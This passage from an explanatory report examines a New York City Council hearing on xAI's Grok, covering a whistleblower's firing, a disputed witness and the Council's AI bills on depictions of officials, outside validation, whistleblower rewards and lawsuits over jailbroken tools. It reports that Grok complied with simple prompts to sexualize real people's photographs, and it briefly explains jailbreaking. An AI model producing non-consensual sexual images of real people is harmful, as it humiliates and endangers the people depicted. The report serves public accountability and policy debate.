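Menin had some reason for doubt, because Kim's lawsuit had been public for four months, The Guardian had covered it, and an employee preparing for a hearing on Grok's safety would normally search the news. But the witness's ignorance is also plausible. SpaceX bought xAI five months after Kim lost his job, so an employee from the SpaceX side might never have met him. The company could also have chosen a witness who knew little about the case, or briefed her narrowly, to avoid testimony that Kim's lawyers could use against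 it.

Perjury is hard to prove on these facts. Under New York law, a prosecutor would have to show that Castillo Madrid intentionally made a false statement that she did not believe. An email or briefing note about Kim with Castillo Madrid's name on it would be strong evidence. Kang mentions no such document, and the Council cannot bring criminal charges itself, so the accusation is Menin's opinion about a witness rather than a finding.

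Her denial also did not rebut Kim, because if she had never heard of his dismissal, she could not testify that it happened for other reasons. According to the published accounts, the company did not dispute the figure of three in 200 or offer another explanation for firing him. In its November statement, it defended Grok's image safeguards but did not address Kim's complaint about weapons.

### Jess Asato's testimony

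Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued the company on 3 June 2026. She alleges that Grok generated explicit images and videos using her likeness without her consent. BKReader reports that she testified about this dispute, but it mentions her directly after describing the 5 October session, so it could be referring to either hearing.

Unlike Menin's picture, the material she described showed a person who had not agreed to it. Her description was also of more serious material than many of the pictures from the January surge. Explicit pictures of a real person meet even the narrower legal definitions that exclude bikini pictures. The videos in her account matter because New York's civil law on sexual deepfakes may not cover still pictures. A New Yorker in the same situation could therefore have a stronger claim under that law than someone with only altered photographs, at least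 against whoever published the material.

Asato's claims are allegations, and the company usually replies that users are responsible for what they request. Reports of the hearing include no reply to her from Castillo Madrid.

Asato's position as a legislator connected the sexual images to another of the Council's concerns, AI depictions of elected officials. Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams, who sponsors the bill on such depictions, warned that AI "poses a serious threat to public trust" because it can show officials saying or doing things they never did. That kind of deception stops working once people know a picture is fake, but a sexual picture of Asato could humiliate her even if everyone who saw it knew Grok had made it.

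### How much of the hearing concerned images

One of the seven subjects in the table above is sexualized images, or 14%. If Asato testified on 16 October, her case would make it two of eight, or 25%. These figures count subjects because the published accounts do not give the length of each exchange. The share of hearing time could be lower, because writers of news releases tend to pick vivid moments, and a sexualized picture of the Speaker is more vivid than a question about data privacy. It could also be higher if the committee's questions about "guardrails" included image filters. A reasonable estimate is about a fifth of the hearing, though anything from a tenth to two-fifths is plausible.

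The news coverage suggests that Menin's picture played a modest part in the Council's rejection of the testimony. EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026) opens with the company's safety protocols for AI in general. The summary in Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026) highlights a former employee's testimony, and Kang writes about bombs, biological weapons and Kim's dismissal without mentioning the picture. CBS News presented the session as a meeting on AI safety. The picture was the clearest test of Grok that anyone described to the Council, but many reporters treated something else as the main story.

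### What the rejection amounted to

"Rejected" is shorthand for the judgments of Menin and De La Rosa, who made two different complaints. The Council does not appear to have voted on the testimony.

One reason the Council rejected the testimony was that the answers were incomplete. EFE quotes Menin, in Spanish, calling them totally and completely unsatisfactory. De La Rosa complained of witnesses "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and rogue AI. The Riverdale Press' headline applies her words to SpaceXAI, but in the article she refers to AI companies in the plural and concludes that "they" cannot regulate themselves. She may therefore also have been criticizing the four companies that testified on 5 October, whose answers had not satisfied Menin either.

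The other complaint was that the answers were untrue. Menin called the company's explanations hardly credible, and her remark to reporters about lying under oath went further. This charge is more serious than incompleteness, and it applied only to SpaceXAI. The evidence for it is also weaker, because the public cannot tell what Castillo Madrid knew about Kim, whereas anyone can see that "could look into that specific instance" does not explain Grok's controls.

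There is no sign of a formal finding, a fine or a referral to prosecutors. By sending a witness, the company weakened the Council's easiest argument in court, that nobody had come. A judge can punish a witness for refusing to answer, but not knowing the answer isn't a refusal. To get further, the Council would probably have to subpoena someone with direct knowledge, such as the head of Grok's safety team, or demand records.

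Records would be more useful than a second afternoon of questions. A staff list from September 2025 could confirm or disprove Kim's figure of three in 200. The log of Menin's request could show what she typed, how many times she tried and whether any filter flagged the result. The company's test results could provide an error rate, which would be better evidence than the one picture in dispute. The committee could demand these records under the City Charter, although the company could ask a judge to protect trade secrets or users' private data.

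The Council chose a milder course. De La Rosa announced that the committee had prepared follow-up letters, along with more legislation and advocacy. Menin argued that the testimony showed why governments worldwide needed to put safeguards on AI, and said in a statement published by BKReader that "self-regulation is not enough." As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a reply to the letters, a second subpoena or a result from the safety team's promised look at Menin's picture. Letters were also unlikely to get answers from the company, which had not replied to Menin's September letter by its deadline.

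## The Council's bills and what they would have changed

After the October hearings, De La Rosa promised more legislation, but none of the Council's main AI bills deals specifically with sexualized images. Intro 504 comes closest, but it protects only elected officials and candidates. Menin's bill on outside testing could have exposed Grok's weakness before the surge if the testers had asked it to undress someone in an image. In late November, Intro 504 was still waiting for a committee vote, and none of the other bills is reported to have reached a vote by the full Council.

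Each bill introduced in the Council is identified by "Intro" and a number. Testimony from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, lists ten that were before the members on 5 October: Intros 161, 504 and 2599 through 2606 (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). Four of them relate most directly to Grok.

| Bill | What it would do | Penalty or remedy | Who would enforce it | Latest reported stage |
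|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intro 504 | Make owners of image, audio and video generators block AI media of officials and candidates who object in writing | Misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction | Prosecutors; the person depicted could also seek a court order | Laid over in committee, late November |
| Intro 2602 | Require outside validation and a human-operated shutdown for AI systems sold or deployed in the city | At least $25,000 for a breach | Probably a city agency | Heard on 5 October |
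| Intro 2605 | Give whistleblowers a share of penalties that AI companies pay | Depends on the law the company broke | Whoever recovers the penalty | Under consideration, 20 October |
| Intro 2600 | Let New Yorkers sue when a jailbroken AI tool harms them | A lawsuit against the company | The person harmed | Heard on 5 October |

### Intro 504 and the people it leaves out

Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams's bill would require the owner of an AI system to prevent users from making manipulated media with the likeness of an official or candidate who has objected in writing. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), the official or candidate must first notify the owner that they do not authorize the system to produce such media. BKReader describes the bill as a prohibition on unauthorized depictions and omits the notice requirement. Even if the bill had been law in January,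 Grok could have generated an image of a council member in a bikini without its owner violating the law, unless the member had already sent the notice.

Williams introduced Intro 504 on 29 January 2026, within a week of the attorneys general's letter to xAI, but she probably did not design it with Grok's bikini pictures in mind, because a similar bill had reached the New York Assembly (2025) almost a year before the surge. As BillTrack50 summarizes it, the state bill would cap fines at $100 per depiction and $100,000 in total, and would not fine a company with reasonable safeguards. A thousand forbidden pictures would reach the state cap, while the city's maximum for the same number would be $2.5 million.

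The bill would have helped few of the people harmed. Ashley St. Clair comments on politics but holds no office, Julie Yukari is a musician, and the Tennessee plaintiffs are teenagers. Jess Asato is an elected official, but in Britain, and a New York court might doubt that a city law was meant to cover her. Menin could have used the law by sending the company a letter, after which Grok should have refused her own request for a sexualized picture of herself.

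New York City has about 8.5 million residents. Its mayor, comptroller, public advocate, five borough presidents and 51 council members total 59 people. Even if state officials and candidates brought the number of letters to 1,000, the bill would protect roughly one resident in 8,500.

That small number makes the duty practical. A company can keep a list of 1,000 names and reference photographs and compare each request with it. If every resident could send a letter, the company would need a face database covering much of the city. A rule against sexual edits of any real person's photograph would protect everyone without requiring such a database.

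Intro 504 also exempts media that a third party processes outside the owner's control. xAI might have relied on this exemption for apps that other companies built on its models. The Tennessee plaintiffs' claim that such requests run on xAI's own servers would weaken that defense.

Menin's Intro 12 also concerns politics. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 12* (2026), it would require candidates and independent groups that spend money on local elections to disclose AI-made material to the Campaign Finance Board, which oversees campaign money. They could not remove provenance data, the hidden record of which tool made a file. The board's director testified at a committee hearing on an amended version on 22 June (Ryan, *Testimony of Paul Seamus Ryan*, 2026). The watchdog group Reinvent Albany (2026) called the bill a first step in helping voters. The bill would not have applied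 to the anonymous users who tagged Grok under strangers' photographs, because they were not running political advertisements.

### Outside validation and the shutdown switch

Intro 2602 covers far more people because it regulates the product. It would ban selling or deploying an AI system in the city until a third party has validated it, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026). Every system would also need a "kill switch" that lets a human shut it down.

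Validation might have missed the problem, depending on what the validator tested. xAI's model cards before the surge reported error rates on biology and chemistry but none on undressing people in photographs. An outside firm that checked the same subjects could have approved Grok in good faith. It would have found the weakness quickly if it had uploaded photographs and asked for revealing edits, as Reuters' reporters did with nine people and a few dozen prompts.

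A validator can also establish much more than Menin did with one picture. Suppose it sends n abusive requests and Grok refuses them all. If the filter really lets through a share p of such requests, the probability of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 300, this falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the validator could report with 95% confidence that fewer than about one request in 100 succeeds. But if 1% succeeded, 100,000 abusive requests a day would still produce 1,000 pictures daily.

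The timing of tests matters as much as their number. Grok gained photo editing in March 2025, and the "Edit image" button arrived around Christmas. If the law required validation only for a new model, xAI could have passed in the spring and added the button in December without another test. To require a second test, the law would have had to cover major changes to how people reach a model, including a link to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Tomkowitz objects that several of the bills require compliance with standards nobody has written yet. The objection is strong for Intro 2602, because the standards would determine whether validators looked at images at all.

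The shutdown switch would have made less difference. xAI was already able to restrict its tools but did not do so until 8 January, eleven days after X began its crisis protocol. The delay came from the company's own decisions, so giving the company a switch would not have shortened it. A switch would also turn off harmless edits, such as the red coat, along with the bikini edits, which gives a company that earns money from the harmless ones a reason to wait.

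As described, Intro 2602 requires only that a human be able to shut the system down. A rule on when the company must do so would be more valuable. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine, and the company refused even though it had the means. The city could, for instance, require a company to pause photo editing once it confirms that its tool is producing CSAM.

The penalty also looks small for a company of SpaceX's size. It would be $25,000 if the city could charge it once, or $275,000 if the city could charge it separately for each of the surge's eleven days, against a business that its owner valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

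### Informants, incident reports and lawsuits

Intro 2605 would pay AI whistleblowers for information. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls it a "first-in-the-nation incentive program." Menin said whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard," Chen reported before the first hearing. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission runs an older program for financial fraud, which pays 10% to 30% of what the government collects in cases above $1 million.

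The city's plan gives whistleblowers a weak incentive. Thirty percent of a $25,000 fine is $7,500, which would tempt few engineers to risk a job at xAI. The reward also depends on a successful penalty, so Devin Kim's warnings about weapons and thin safety staffing might have earned him nothing unless they also showed that the company had broken a law.

The Consumer Federation of America and its allies had already warned the authorities about Grok Imagine in August 2025, so lack of warning was not the main problem with the images. An insider could have added evidence that outsiders lacked, such as internal test results or an email rejecting a filter because it would drive away subscribers. That evidence would probably have mattered more in the later lawsuits than in preventing the surge.

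Intro 2601, on reporting AI incidents, might have helped sooner. The company gave the public no figures while researchers were estimating the number of sexualized images from samples. A 72-hour deadline like the one in the state's RAISE Act, counted from the start of X's crisis protocol on 28 December, would have fallen on 31 December, the first of nine days in which Grok posted about 4.4 million images. But the city would have to define an incident broadly enough to include sexual images, which the RAISE Act's definition does not cover. Tomkowitz supports openness about incidents but wants companies to have time to verify the facts and judge their importance. Because three days is little time to count millions of images, one compromise is a short early notice followed by a fuller report.

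Separately from the October package, Council Member Julie Won has proposed an office to take complaints about AI. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) places it in the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, with an online portal and a director who could recommend enforcement. The bill was in committee in June. A New Yorker whose report to X went unanswered could have complained to the office, which might have noticed dozens of similar complaints in the first days of January. However, the office would handle alleged violations of consumer protection law, which does not clearly cover someone who never used Grok.

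Victims might have gained the most from Intro 2600, which Gioino describes as creating a right to sue AI companies when "jailbroken tools" cause harm. Jailbreaking means getting past a model's limits, usually with a cleverly worded prompt. In January, many users just typed "put her in a bikini" and Grok complied. A narrow definition of jailbreaking would therefore let victims sue only when someone had tricked a filter, which would exclude claims against companies that had no working filter.

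SpaceXAI's defense could help plaintiffs. The company has blamed "bad actors" who worked to get around its safeguards, which is close to saying they jailbroke Grok. A lawyer for St. Clair, who lives in the city, could quote that statement to show that the law applied. St. Clair would still have to overcome Section 230. The Council could avoid the argument over jailbreaking by basing the claim on the harm, regardless of what the user typed.

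### Free speech and satire

Intro 504 has the most serious constitutional problem of these bills. Courts are especially protective of speech about politicians, and the bill would let politicians decide which AI pictures of themselves people can make. Its summary does not limit it to sexual or deceptive material, so it could block a voter from making a satirical picture of a council member asleep at work.

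*Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal case in California, shows how a judge might respond. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and Musk shared it on X. California then passed a law that let people sue over materially deceptive AI media about elections. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." He reasoned that the state could rely on narrower measures and on other people's replies to false speech. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. That month he also rejected a companion law, which X had joined in challenging, because of Section 230. The companion law required large platforms to block or label such media.

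California's law required deception and a connection to elections. Intro 504 looks more vulnerable because it requires neither and applies all year. Its supporters could reply that it restricts companies and leaves the satirist free to draw the sleeping politician by hand. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because burdening the tools of speech can burden speech itself. Courts haven't settled how far that protection extends to image generators, though a user's political message would probably add some weight toward protection.

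X Corp. has raised related objections in Minnesota, where it sued in April 2025 over a state law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes meant to influence an election. X argues that the threat of prosecution pushes platforms to remove lawful political speech when in doubt, and that Section 230 overrides the law. This suit is separate from the company's 2026 challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. The concern about excessive removal also applies to Intro 504, because a company facing a misdemeanor charge for each depiction might block every edit of a listed official, including a newspaper's request to brighten a photograph of the mayor.

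A law limited to realistic sexual images made without consent would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. In *State v. Casillas* in 2020, Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, even though it applied the strictest test for limits on speech. The comparison is imperfect because those images were real and their release exposed something private, while a fake nude reveals nothing true about the person's body. Public figures also have to tolerate crude satire. In *Hustler v. Falwell* in 1988, the US Supreme Court protected a parody about a preacher having sex with his mother. But readers could not reasonably take that text for fact, whereas Grok can make a photorealistic nude that people believe, or that humiliates its subject even if they don't.

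Intro 504 therefore covers too much speech and protects too few people. A ban on sexual edits of real people's photographs would not apply to the example of the sleeping council member but would cover that of the high school student. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota's objections to that state's nudification ban show that such a ban would still need careful wording, particularly for art and medical pictures.

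### Federal pressure and the city's reach

Menin presents local regulation as a response to federal inaction. She told Gioino that the city regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons" while AI has very little regulation. She taught a course at Columbia University called "When Cities Take the Lead."

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a bill, but President Trump later set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It sued Colorado first, and five weeks later the state had "gutted its own law," as Gioino puts it. New York City could face similar pressure, and the Justice Department has already supported Musk's company against Minnesota's nudification ban.

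To block a local law, the task force still has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Only Congress can pass a new statute that overrides local rules. Trump's December 2025 order also told his advisers to exempt child safety protections from their proposal to override state AI laws. A city rule aimed at sexual images of children would therefore be a less likely target than a general validation requirement for all AI.

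Geography is a harder limit on what the bills could do. A city inspector can close a nail salon, but Grok runs in data centers elsewhere, and a user in Ohio can alter a photograph of a woman in Brooklyn. A ban on deploying an unvalidated system in New York might block the woman's access to Grok without stopping the user in Ohio. The company has already varied its filters by users' apparent location, so it could comply in New York without changing Grok for users elsewhere.

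Local rules sometimes spread anyway, because a company may find one product cheaper to maintain than two. The Constitution leaves some room for state and local rules that affect business elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states. New York could set conditions for products offered to its residents, but it would have more trouble imposing penalties over a picture that someone requested and viewed in Ohio.

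The city has had trouble enforcing Local Law 144 even within its borders. The law requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Testing an image generator takes more specialized staff than checking whether a company has posted an audit, so Intro 2602 would need money for enforcement as well as a penalty.

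### Costs, and what companies and advocates told the Council

Business groups object most to the validation bill. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece in a publication for New York start-ups, warns that a city permit system for every AI tool would hit small companies hardest. If validation cost $50,000, a start-up with $500,000 in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it, while SpaceX would spend a negligible share of its revenue. Tomkowitz adds that broad definitions could cover ordinary customer service software, and recommends limiting the requirement to high-risk uses and replacing approval with risk assessments and documentation.

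Exempting small companies would reduce the cost, but it would also exempt many apps that undress people, because small developers make them. A limit based on what a tool does would work better. The city could exempt a restaurant's booking chatbot but require testing of any product that can edit photographs of people, whatever its maker's size. Tomkowitz's other alternative, documentation without approval, would have been weaker in Grok's case, because xAI was already publishing model cards that omitted the relevant tests.

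The Chamber also opposes the right to sue and the whistleblower payments, arguing that they would encourage speculative lawsuits, but it supports protecting employees who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith. It doubts that the city needs its own rules now that the state has the RAISE Act. The city's proposed rules and the state act overlap on catastrophic risks, but the act does not cover a surge of sexual pictures, so this argument is weak as applied to Grok.

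At the 5 October hearing, Jumaane Williams asked witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google which guardrail they would resist most (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had addressed a similar question in Congress. According to Gioino, Altman asked senators for regulation in 2023 but told them in 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be a disaster. Intro 2602 relies on outside validators, which is milder than a government license, but Tomkowitz argues that it could still work as an approval system.

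Menin also asked the four companies about insurance. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, none of their witnesses could estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or confirm that their company had liability insurance for one. EPIC's lawyer Mayu Tobin-Miyaji testified that day, and in the heading of its account, EPIC appealed for action on "the AI harms already affecting New Yorkers." For the people in Grok's pictures, that would mean a rule on sexual edits and a fast way to get the results taken down. The Council could require both without settling how likely a catastrophe is.
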